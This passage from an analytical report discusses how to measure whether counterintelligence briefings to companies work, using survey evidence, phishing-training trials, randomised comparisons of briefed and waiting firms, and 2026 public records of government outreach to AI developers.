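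These men worked at universities, so their cases don't show that briefings to companies lead to false accusations. But investigators treated ordinary scientific contact with China as suspicious, and a badly designed briefing could teach a company's employees to make the same mistake about a colleague.

Matthew Olsen, then the head of the National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022 after a review. He said he had found no evidence that bias had driven the decisions of the people who worked on it, and that the Chinese government's efforts to steal technology were a serious threat. But he acknowledged that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department replaced the initiative with a broader strategy that also covered countries such as Russia and Iran.

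The government can reasonably argue that the threat was real, given Xu's conviction. Its supporters can also argue that prosecutors ought to drop weak cases. But the accusations still harmed people. Chen spent a year under indictment, and Hu lost his university job and got it back only after his acquittal.

The effects probably spread beyond the people prosecutors charged. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, though fear this widespread would be hard to explain that way alone.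 There was also no earlier survey to compare it with, so the results don't show how much of the fear came from the initiative.

This fear can undermine outreach. Foreign services often approach employees with family or professional ties to the service's country, so these employees may be the first to see an approach. If they expect the FBI to treat them as suspects, they have good reason not to report it. The engineer who helped catch Xu was born in China and had given a talk there without telling GE. If he had refused to talk to the FBI for fear of prosecution, Xu would probably have stayed in China.

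An evaluation should therefore count the innocent people a programme brings under suspicion as well as the spies it catches. For example, 5 of a company's 10,000 employees might secretly work for a foreign service. Before a briefing, their colleagues report one of the five, along with 10 innocent people. Afterwards, they report three of the five, along with 110 innocent people. Counting only the spies would show a threefold increase but leave out the 100 additional innocent people who came under suspicion.

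A second briefing might describe specific behaviour, such as copying files unrelated to one's job, and not mention national origin. If colleagues then reported the same three spies but only 30 innocent people, the second briefing would be much better, even though the number of spies caught would be the same.

To make this comparison, a firm and the FBI would need to record how many people they looked into, how many they cleared, how long that took, and whether anyone lost access, pay or a job in the meantime. They should also check whether employees of one origin make up a larger share of those cleared than of the workforce. For example, if that group makes up 10% of the staff but 60% of those cleared, colleagues are probably reporting them because of their origin. The firm should keep these records confidential, since a leak would further harm the people who were cleared, but it could safely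 share the totals with an evaluator.

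## Testing effects with surveys, exercises and comparison groups

Reports and court cases are by-products of other work, so evaluators who want better evidence usually have to collect new data. The cheapest option is to ask people what they thought of a briefing. An exercise with a fake recruiter costs more, but it shows what employees do when approached. Comparing firms that have had a briefing with similar firms still waiting for one can show whether the briefing caused any difference between them.

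### Surveys of the people agencies brief

Australia's domestic security service, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), publishes the results of its surveys. According to its *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), it sent a questionnaire to 55 regular recipients of its advice, and 39 replied. They rated the advice on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant "high" impact, defined as timely and practical advice that directly shaped the recipient's decisions. Every respondent rated ASIO's operational advice on espionage and foreign interference high.

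We can learn little about companies from this result, because everyone ASIO surveyed that year belonged to a federal government body or a state police force. They also received its advice often, so an organisation that had stopped reading ASIO's reports probably wouldn't have been on the list. Sixteen of the 55 didn't answer, and if none of them would have given a high rating, the share of high ratings among all 55 would be at most 71%.

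ASIO also changed its target every year. In 2022–23 it wanted 80% of respondents to rate this advice high, and only 68% did. The next year it wanted 90% to rate it medium or high, which is easier to achieve. ASIO would have met either target in 2023–24, but whether it met its target in one year can't be compared directly with whether it did in another, because the targets differed. With a few dozen respondents, a change in who replied could also explain part of the jump from 68% to 100%.

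An earlier survey did include companies. ASIO (2019) used an independent survey of 74 senior people in government and industry. Its business liaison unit also held nine briefings that year and asked the audiences at six of them for feedback. 97% of respondents said the session had met their expectations, up from 92% the year before. However, this doesn't show that the sessions were useful, because people who expected little could have given the same answer.

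A briefing can satisfy its audience or change their behaviour, and it can do either without the other. An engineer might enjoy a talk, remember the best story in it, and still accept $500 from a fake consultant six weeks later. A security director might give a poor rating to an agent who bluntly tells her that her copying rules are useless, but still replace the rules.

Surveys can ask about behaviour instead of satisfaction. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence agency, collects figures on the share of cyber incidents that federal bodies report to it. Only 35% of them reported at least half of the incidents they observed in 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. Yet 62% told their own executives about at least 80% of their incidents. Some may have considered most of their incidents too minor to pass on to ASD.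 Even so, the figures show a gap between noticing incidents and reporting them, which a satisfaction score would not measure.

ASIO's reports also contain some evidence of how recipients behaved. In 2018–19 it warned organisations that foreign services were using LinkedIn to find targets, and ASIO credits the warning with prompting people with security clearances to report approaches. Security teams at a few organisations were considering new policies, such as limits on social media. In 2023–24 the global head of security at a large defence contractor told all of the company's security teams to set up insider threat programmes based on the Australian model. These are outcomes, or close to them, but ASIO chose the examples and doesn't say how many reports it received or how many recipients did nothing. According to its May 2026 budget statement, ASIO still uses confirmation from stakeholders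 and case studies to judge its advice, and plans to do so until 2030.

A survey would be more useful if it asked the same people the same questions before a briefing and three months after it, and if employees at some firms that had no briefing answered them too. It could also include a short test, such as showing employees ten messages, five from genuine recruiters and five from fake ones, and asking which they would report. Someone who flags all ten has become more suspicious but hasn't learned to tell genuine recruiters from fake ones. People may still answer more carefully on a test than they would when busy at work.

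Britain's NPSA gives employers some tools for measuring the effects of its Think Before You Link campaign. The campaign pack lists baseline measures among the preparations, recommends surveys or focus groups afterwards, and refers employers to a separate guide on evaluating such campaigns. NPSA doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the campaign's effects, although it or individual employers may have done one privately.

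NPSA may also have useful data from the campaign's app. The app's developer, 3 Sided Cube, says users can report suspicious profiles through it for NPSA to investigate. Employers launch the campaign at different times, so if NPSA knew where each user worked, it could check whether reports rose at each employer just after the campaign launched there. An employer that counted only reports to its own security manager would miss those made through the app.

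### What phishing trials found

In a simulated approach, a consenting firm has a fake recruiter write to some of its staff and then counts how many reply and how many report the message. Because the evaluator knows how many staff were approached, they can easily calculate the share of approaches reported. The nearest large body of evidence comes from tests of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password.

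In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed one of the largest such trials. It covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a training page. Two groups got general advice and two got advice about the particular email they had fallen for. Within each pair, one group got a page to read and the other an interactive exercise.

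Averaged across the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the training groups. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is too large to put down to chance but small in practice. If a firm sent such an email to 1,000 employees, the training would stop about 17 of them from clicking, and about 120 would click anyway.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the page, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. People who finished the interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Staff also had to take a security course every year, and those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken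 it more than a year before.

Other trials have been similarly discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that in a test of voluntary training at a large company, 801 employees with the training clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 without it. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, concluded from another large study that such training is still ineffective. One exception is a 2017 experiment with 355 students and staff at a university, described in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026). Mindfulness training made people less likely to fall for a phishing email ten days later than either no training or extra training in rules.

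Lain's explanation in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) is that training helped because the test reminded employees of the threat, and few of them read the content. If briefings work the same way, a short reminder every few months might do as much good as an hour's talk. An evaluator could check by giving one group the talk and another only the reminder. Comparing the talk with no outreach wouldn't show whether its content added anything beyond the reminder.

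The San Diego trial also shows why an exercise needs a control group. About 31% of the control group clicked on an email about holiday policy, but under 2% clicked on one about an Outlook password. A firm that used the first email before a briefing and the second afterwards would see clicks fall by about 95% even if nobody had learned anything.

### How far a phishing click resembles a recruitment attempt

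Phishing and recruitment by a fake consultancy both involve a message from someone who is lying about who they are, and the employee has to notice that something is wrong. People click on a phishing link in seconds, often without thinking. A recruiter's target may have days to consider an offer and weeks to have second thoughts, which gives a briefing more chances to help. But the target also has more reason to say yes, because the money is real and the first task is harmless. A phishing email often contains a clue such as an odd web address, whereas a fake consultancy's first message may look exactly like a genuine one.

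The outcomes also differ. Ho and colleagues describe data on whether employees opened an email, clicked and finished the training, but not on whether they reported the email. That trial counts an employee who ignores a phishing email as a success, but in a counterintelligence exercise the same employee would have protected herself without warning her colleagues.

Raising the reporting rate matters more when a foreign service contacts only a few people. If 50 employees receive the same phishing email and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the firm will almost certainly hear about it, so a higher rate would add little. If a recruiter writes to three engineers, each with the same 10% chance, the chance that at least one reports it is only 27%. Raising each engineer's chance to 20% increases this to 49%.

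The phishing trials are therefore good evidence that employees can take a generic online course, or click past it, without changing their behaviour much. They are weaker evidence about talks by agents who have investigated real cases, because the audience can't click past a talk. Anyone who claims that such talks work much better should still have to show it, and an exercise is a good way to do so.

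### Running a simulated approach

Suppose a firm with 1,000 engineers agrees to take part. The evaluator randomly picks 500 to attend a briefing in March and schedules the other 500 for September. In May, every engineer receives a message offering paid work from one of several invented consultancies. Both groups get the same mix of messages, spread over several weeks so that the engineers don't all compare them at once. If 20% of the briefed engineers report the message and 10% of the others do, the briefing has probably doubled the reporting rate.

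The true effect might be larger, because some of the engineers who attended in March will have told colleagues what they heard. It might also fade. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four to five months of training, and one study in which the gain disappeared after a month. A second round of messages in August would show how much of the effect remained.

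The evaluator should also count how many genuine recruiters the engineers report. If those reports double as well, the briefing may have made people suspicious of every job offer.

Software can spoil the results too. In two months of the San Diego trial, an email filter quarantined nearly all the test messages for part of the control group, and the researchers had to discard that data. Automatic link checks by a Microsoft program also registered as clicks by employees. Before a recruitment exercise, the firm should check that its filters will let the messages through.

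An exercise with fake recruiters is harder to justify than a phishing test. UC San Diego Health's employees knew that it ran phishing tests, though not when, and it assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. The outside researchers saw only anonymised data. The university's review board decided that their work didn't count as human subjects research, partly because UC San Diego Health had collected the data anyway. A new recruiter experiment probably couldn't rely on that argument. It would also touch on more private matters, since an employee who answers a job offer may be short of money or want to leave, and would not want a manager to know.

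Besides getting the firm's consent, the evaluator should make sure employees know in advance that the firm may test them and that they can opt out without giving a reason. The exchange should end with the first reply, before anyone does unpaid work or shares something confidential, and the evaluator should explain the exercise to them soon afterwards. Managers and the FBI should receive totals but no names. The evaluator must not select people by national origin or pretend to know their relatives abroad, even though real recruiters do both. Networking sites may forbid fake accounts, so the firm may need the site's permission or have to use email instead. The local FBI office should know about the exercise so that its agents don't investigate the fictitious consultancy.

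These limits make the test less realistic. It can show how people respond to a first message, but a real recruiter may spend months building trust before asking for anything improper.

### Comparing firms that have had a briefing with firms still waiting

An exercise measures employees' responses to invented approaches. To learn whether outreach changes what happens with real ones, the evaluator has to compare firms. The most reliable method is to decide at random which firms get their briefing first. Suppose an agency has 400 suitable firms but can brief only 200 in the first half of the year. It could proceed as follows:

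1. Before drawing lots, write down the list of firms and the definition of a valid report.
2. Sort the firms into similar groups, for example by size and past reporting, and draw lots within each group.
3. Brief the first 200, and give the others no general briefing for six months.
4. Count the firms in each half that make at least one valid report about an approach from those six months. The analysts who judge the reports shouldn't know which firms have had a briefing.
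5. Compare the two halves as originally drawn, including firms that turned the briefing down, and then brief the second half.

Drawing lots deals with the problem that agencies choose the firms most at risk, because chance alone decides which half is briefed first. But an agent may still call a favourite firm early, or a security director may pass the slides to a friend at a firm that is still waiting. Both would make the briefing look less effective than it is. The agency should log these contacts but keep each firm in its original half. Otherwise the firms that sought help early, which may be the most alert ones, would all be counted in the briefed group.

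If drawing lots among individual firms is impractical, an agency can introduce a programme in one region after another. The FBI could start with 14 of its 56 field offices and add 14 more each quarter, in random order. Suppose the share of firms making a valid report rises in the first quarter from 10% to 18% in the areas that have started and, because a spy case is in the national news, from 10% to 14% in the others. The programme's effect is then about 4 percentage points, since the other 4 points of the rise would have happened anyway.

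This design reduces leakage between neighbouring firms, and every region gets the programme within a year. But once the last offices start, no region is left for comparison, so the design can't show long-term effects well. A local event can also distort the results. For example, an arrest at one region's largest employer might lead to a burst of reports unrelated to the programme.

For briefings that have already happened, the evaluator can only compare briefed firms with similar firms that weren't briefed. Each firm briefed in 2024 could be paired with an unbriefed firm with the same size, technology and reporting history. The main danger is that the paired firms differ in a way the records don't show. For example, an agent may have visited a firm because of a secret tip that spies were interested in it, and that firm would probably have had more to report even without the visit.

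The evaluator can check whether the paired firms had similar trends in reporting for several years before the briefing. The evaluator can also look at something the briefing shouldn't affect, such as reports of ordinary invoice fraud. If the briefed firms also started reporting more fraud, the cause may be new security staff rather than the briefing. Passing both checks makes a result more believable, but a randomised comparison would still be better evidence.

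### How many firms a comparison needs

Comparisons often fail because they include too few firms. By the usual standard, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect it is looking for, which statisticians call 80% power. The test should also be strict enough to report a difference only 5% of the time if there isn't one, counting both increases and decreases. If p₁ is the share of firms with the outcome in one group and p₂ is the share in the other, then approximately:

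firms per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 comes from using 80% power and a 5% two-sided test. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of firms that make a valid report, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 firms per group.

| Change to detect | Firms per group |
|---|---|
| Firms making a valid report rise from 10% to 20% | about 200 |
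| The same, but only 60% of firms accept the briefing, so the rise is from 10% to 16% | about 490 |
| Firms suffering a theft in a year fall from 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |
| The same, but firms discover only half of the thefts, so the fall is from 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Firms suffering a theft within five years fall from 9.6% to 4.9% | about 470 |

An agency that works with several hundred firms could run a trial that measures reporting. A trial that measures theft over one year would need about 4,600 firms in total, and more than twice as many if half of the thefts stay hidden. Following firms for five years would greatly reduce that number, but the comparison group would have to wait five years for its briefing, and the briefed group would probably need regular refreshers for the effect to last.

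A small trial can miss a real effect. With 50 firms per group, an evaluator would have about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of firms reporting. If the result was not statistically significant, officials might cancel a programme that had doubled that share. The evaluator should publish the range of effects that the data are consistent with, since "no significant difference" could mean anything from no effect to a large one. The problem is worst in industries with few firms.

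Testing employees instead of counting firms provides more data, but less than it seems if everyone at a firm gets the same treatment, because colleagues share managers and rules and tend to behave alike. Suppose an evaluator briefs ten firms, leaves ten others waiting, and then tests 100 employees at each. If the correlation between colleagues' responses is 0.05, the evaluator has to divide the 2,000 employees by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. They provide about as much information as 336 unrelated people, fewer than the 400 needed to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. Drawing lots among employees within each firm, as in the earlier exercise, largely avoids this loss.

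### Whether it is ethical to make firms wait

Many officials will object to withholding warnings from firms for a statistical comparison. They are right about specific warnings, which should go out at once to firms in either group. The evaluator can record these warnings and check afterwards whether one group received more.

General briefings are different because most firms have to wait for them anyway. If an agency has 400 firms to brief and can reach only 200 in six months, the other 200 will wait however it chooses the first group. Choosing that group by lot adds no delay overall and lets the agency test whether the briefings are worth giving. A firm in the second group might still suffer a theft that an earlier briefing would have prevented, but some firms would face that risk under any order.

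This argument is weaker if the agency already knows which firms are in the most danger. It should brief those firms first and run the trial among the rest, though the result may not apply to the firms briefed first. If the agency has enough agents to brief every firm immediately, it has no good reason to make any of them wait. It could instead compare two versions of the briefing, such as a general talk and one with practice at spotting fake recruiters.

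### Learning from warnings that nobody should delay

Agencies already send many specific warnings about computer attacks, and the results show what an evaluator could measure. Martin (2026) reported in *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that ASD notified organisations of possible attacks more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026, almost 80% more than the year before. The warnings helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. One alert, sent to 340 organisations in May about flaws in website-management software, led to the confirmation of more than 60 incidents.

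Those numbers are better than a count of warnings because they show that some recipients looked and found something. However, ASD does not say how many recipients acted or how many attacks the warnings prevented.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin's news outlet in 2023 that some recipients thought its warnings were a scam, and that some warnings arrived after the attackers had already locked the victim's files. Only about 2% of the organisations it detected under attack received a warning. A call warning about a fake recruiter could easily meet the same suspicion, because briefings teach people to distrust strangers who claim to work for a security agency. ASD tells recipients who have doubts to ring its hotline and quote a reference number.

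The FBI's records show how difficult it can be to measure even the delay in notifying victims. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, published in 2019, examined a database with 20,803 notifications to victims of hacking. At least 61 were dated before an agency first observed the incident. Some organisations appeared under several names, and 29 of the 31 field agents the auditors interviewed did not use the required category when they asked another office to notify a victim. The auditors therefore couldn't work out how long victims usually waited. The FBI planned to replace the database that year, so its records may be better now.

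The auditors also heard from 14 organisations that had received notifications. Seven said at least one notification came too late, or with too little detail, for them to use. One company learned of an attack nine months after it happened, had trouble finding its old network logs, and had to hire outside help. Only four of the 14 were dissatisfied with the FBI overall, so at least three of the seven were not, despite getting a notification they couldn't use. The group was too small to show how common such complaints are, but the answers are another reason for evaluators to ask firms what they were able to do with a warning as well as whether they were pleased to get it.

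Agents told the auditors that a useful notification gives the affected internet addresses, the dates, and enough detail for the victim to search its logs. A notification about a fake recruiter would give the name on the account, the site it used, the dates, and some of the wording. The firm could then search its email and ask staff whether anyone had heard from that person. Much of this information may be classified, and some agents said they had to get it downgraded before sharing it. An evaluator should therefore record when the agency learned of the approach, when it had a version it could share, and when the firm received that version.

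An agency can also run randomised trials of these warnings without delaying any of them. Every firm would get the full warning immediately, and the agency would randomly choose which firms also get a call from an agent two days later. It could then compare how many firms in each group had found the employees the recruiter contacted, and how long that took.

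## What is publicly known about outreach to AI developers

An evaluator would want to know what outreach AI developers have already received before trying any of these methods with them. Public documents from 2025 and 2026 show developers briefing Congress, agencies publishing warnings and officials promising partnerships, but they don't appear to confirm that any counterintelligence agency has briefed a developer's staff about foreign recruiters.

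Such briefings may well have taken place. An agency has little reason to reveal which companies it is warning, and a company that hopes to go public has little reason to announce that spies are interested in its engineers. An evaluator should therefore record these firms as "unknown" rather than "unbriefed". Otherwise, companies that were briefed privately could end up in the comparison group, which would make outreach look less effective than it is.

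### Who has briefed whom

In the best-documented briefings, AI companies informed the government. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered new models with advanced hacking abilities and touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it held several briefings with congressional committees and one with the White House that week. In May, Anthropic gave committee members a live demonstration of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, according to the committee.

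The classified meetings were mainly about what AI models can do to other people's computers. They also dealt with Chinese efforts to copy American technology, but they were not counterintelligence outreach. An engineer at either company would have learned nothing from them about fake consultancies.

AI companies warn their employees about spies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's training in which a spy brings a child to a playground, befriends an employee and asks about work. Trainers also warn about offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and attempts at seduction, and they tell staff to wipe whiteboards and not to wear the company's logo outside the office. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Much of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the training. The article doesn't mention any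 agency's involvement, so the playground story may have come from the FBI or from OpenAI's security team.

The effect of any government briefing is what it adds to this training. Suppose 10% of untrained employees would report a stranger like the one at the playground, 30% would after the company's own course, and 35% would after both the course and an FBI talk. The talk would add 5 percentage points, but someone who compared OpenAI with a firm that trains nobody would credit it with 25.

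Officials have also made general statements. In October 2026 prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recording device in a conference room. His lawyer noted that prosecutors had charged him only under a law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Announcing the arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", though the FBI's counterintelligence squads have reportedly lost staff. Days later Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that companies "need to be wary" of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). Roman Rozhavsky's video about virtual recruitment includes an offer to work with companies, according to Steptoe, but it is addressed to every industry.

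| Contact | Who informed whom | Main subject | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefings, spring 2026 | Developers to Congress | Hacking by AI models | The meetings took place |
| Mythos demonstration, May 2026 | Anthropic to Congress | Finding software flaws | The demonstration took place |
| Staff training | Developers to their own employees | Spies who befriend or bribe staff | Some of the content |
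| FBI video, 2026 | FBI to all companies | Fake recruiters | The content |
| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | Three agencies to developers | Misuse of access to models | The content |
| Agency briefing on recruiters for a developer's staff | Agency to developer | Fake recruiters | No confirmed example |

### What former officials told Congress

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Former officials argued that the intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies building the most advanced models. H.R. McMaster, a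 national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the range of targets had grown and now especially included private companies.

People who served presidents of both parties see the same problem. But these witnesses were no longer in government, and Defense One's account gives no figures for how many developers the agencies had briefed or how many had asked for help. Their testimony is a good reason to look for a gap in outreach, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, also called for stronger partnerships with the private sector, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full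 Committee Hearing* (2026). His opening statement did not include a way to tell whether such partnerships were working.

### How the quantum orders compare

Defense One also reported that the White House had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum technology. The difference between the two is smaller than this suggests.

President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology on June 22, 2026, but only one deals with counterintelligence. That order, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), requires the FBI's director to propose how many staff it would take to expand an existing team that protects quantum research. IoT World Today's *FBI Warns of Foreign Adversary Threat to Quantum Technology* reports that the FBI announced the team on an earlier World Quantum Day as a joint effort with its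 intelligence and security partners. Under the order, other agencies must coordinate with this team on all outreach to the quantum industry and universities about threats and security.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a clause in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies that hold advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet employees and improving the security of data centres. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* points out that companies are free to decline. The agencies also have wide discretion, because a partnership that covered only locks and cameras at a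 data centre would satisfy the clause.

The AI memorandum arguably offers companies more than the quantum order, which doesn't mention vetting or data centres. But outreach under the quantum order would be easier to audit, because one team coordinates all of it and could keep a single log of the firms that agencies have briefed. The AI memorandum lets four bodies set up partnerships and requires them to coordinate only "when practicable", so an auditor would probably have to combine several logs. The memorandum's partnership clause also gives no role to the FBI, the main source of outreach to companies.

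Neither document requires anyone to measure whether outreach works. The quantum order required a report to the President on the FBI team within 60 days, by August 21, but the bureau could satisfy that requirement by stating how many people it wanted. The order does provide for other measurements, creating a national centre to assess the performance of quantum computers and calling for a way to track jobs in the industry.

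The second order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), is about replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. It sets deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important civilian systems and requires annual progress reports on national security systems. The White House could also have asked for an annual report on outreach, such as one on the share of priority firms the team had briefed.

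The AI memorandum also does not require reports on how many developers joined a partnership or what they received. It does require reports on some contracts. If an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly violated the memorandum's policies, its head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

### David Feith's proposals

The House Intelligence Committee held another hearing in early September, where David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, made more detailed proposals in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. His main idea is a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which a company's technology becomes important enough that Chinese intelligence has every reason to want it. A fusion startup might cross it when a prototype suddenly works, even though few security officials had reason to know the company six months earlier.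 Feith argued that Washington has no systematic way to notice when a company crosses the threshold, and that officials too often learn of a company only after it wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion.

He wants the intelligence agencies to work with the FBI and other departments to identify companies as they cross the threshold. The government would then offer each one a designated counterintelligence contact, better threat intelligence, a voluntary security assessment and advice on insider threats and foreign investors. Stronger obligations would apply only to companies that receive something in return, such as classified information or a sensitive contract.

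Feith proposed a "security compact" between the government and the leading AI developers. The government would share classified intelligence, help to vet employees and investigate incidents, and respond quickly when something went wrong. Developers would have to meet "serious standards" for monitoring, suppliers and access to sensitive systems. The June memorandum already includes much of the government's part, so the main addition is the set of requirements for developers. Feith didn't specify in the testimony who would set the standards or what would happen to a developer that failed to meet them.

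The threshold would help evaluators because it sets a date by which outreach should have started. Suppose a startup crosses it in March, a fake recruiter writes to an engineer in May, and an agent first contacts the company in June. The outreach came too late to warn the engineer about the recruiter, however good the briefing was. As with a list of priority firms, officials would have to write down the criteria in advance. Feith also said a founder who faces a suspicious approach should know whom to call and should get useful help. A survey could cover both, but he didn't propose one.

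No agency appears to have replied publicly to these proposals. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Crawford opened the hearing by saying that the current structure might be appropriate, or might need "targeted reform" or "fundamental change". The closest thing to official dissent was an FBI spokesperson's statement to NPR, on another occasion, that the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces.

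### The senators' letter as a baseline survey

On April 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley sent the same nine questions to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The letter went to most of the best-known American developers, so it could have served as a baseline survey of the industry.

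Three questions were about vetting, insider threats and whether the company could protect its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Three more were about who has access to the weights and how many Chinese nationals the company employs. Two were about whether the company had a policy of notifying the government, one if a foreign actor obtained weights or other sensitive information and the other if an AI model tried to leak them. The last was about what government support would be useful.

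The senators didn't ask whether an agency had ever briefed the company, how many approaches its employees had reported, or how many of those it had passed on. Their questions about notification come closest, but they concern incidents at a much later stage than a recruiter's first message. A company could have an excellent policy for reporting stolen weights without having one for suspicious job offers.

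The senators wanted answers by May 26. None of the companies appears to have published a reply, so outsiders can't tell who answered. On October 7 Banks asked the Pentagon to obtain similar information from developers about their counterintelligence measures, most sensitive assets and controls on employee access, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He may have found the companies' answers incomplete or wanted the military to do its own assessment. He also cited Linwei Ding's economic espionage conviction, which a judge had thrown out in August.

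Complete answers would still be useful. An evaluator could use the number of people with privileged access to the weights to calculate coverage. If a developer had 400 such people and 60 of them had attended an FBI briefing, coverage would be 15%. The answers could also show change over time. If four of the nine companies had a notification policy in 2026 and seven had one in 2027, the increase would not be a sampling error, since the figures cover all nine. But the cause could be a briefing, the arrest at OpenAI or the senators' letter itself.

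A chief executive answering the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee has good reason to make the company's security sound strong, so a "yes" to the question about protecting weights would be weak evidence. A headcount is easier to check. The question about Chinese nationals measures where people come from rather than what they do, and it could make employees of Chinese origin more afraid to report approaches.

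The senators could fill the largest gap with a second letter asking when an agency last briefed the company about recruiters, how many approaches employees reported in the past year, and how many of those the company passed on to the government.

### The advisory on distillation

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The advisory is easier to evaluate than a general warning because the agencies asked for specific actions. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to the agencies, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled 18 American models using millions of queries.

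Edwards (2026), in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, lists three steps that the agencies wanted American developers to take at once:

- Monitor for unusual accounts, such as a subscription with far more use than its price would suggest.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the text is less valuable for training.
- Share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models, since the Chinese companies spread their requests across all of them.

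CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged companies to take "immediate steps", according to MeriTalk, so an evaluator could reasonably look for changes within weeks. Distillation is easier to study than a conversation at a playground because a developer can examine its own records of accounts and queries. It could compare how long suspected distillers' accounts stayed open before and after September 8. A drop in the typical time from, say, 20 days to 6 would be encouraging. But the White House had been accusing Chinese companies of distillation since at least April, so the time may already have been falling. An evaluator would need several months of earlier data to check.

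The number of accounts developers close would be as hard to interpret as the number of suspicious contact reports. Distillers may also move from a developer with strict checks to one with weak checks, or to a reseller. An evaluation could detect these moves only with data from several companies, so it would depend on developers having taken the third step.

Developers are unlikely to publicise the second step, altering answers to suspected distillers, since distillers would then know to look for this. It could also harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects. An evaluator with access to a developer's records should therefore count how many legitimate customers received worse answers, as well as how many distillers did.

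The agencies don't appear to have published how many developers took these steps. In November, two House committee chairmen released a report that described Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The investigation began in April, so some or all of this activity may have happened before September, and the report therefore isn't evidence that the advisory failed.

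The advisory covers misuse of model access, not recruitment, so even if it stopped all distillation, that would be almost no evidence of whether outreach protects employees from recruiters.

### What a researcher could learn today

A researcher could work out from public records what officials asked developers to do and when. The dates are useful because several events in the autumn of 2026 could each have made employees more alert. The advisory came out on September 8, technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, the deadline for the AI partnerships passed in early October, and prosecutors announced the arrest at OpenAI on October 13. If OpenAI's staff reported twice as many suspicious contacts in November as in August, a researcher couldn't attribute the increase to an FBI talk given in October without much better evidence. Comparing OpenAI with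 another developer would be imperfect, because the arrest probably alarmed OpenAI's employees more than those at other companies.

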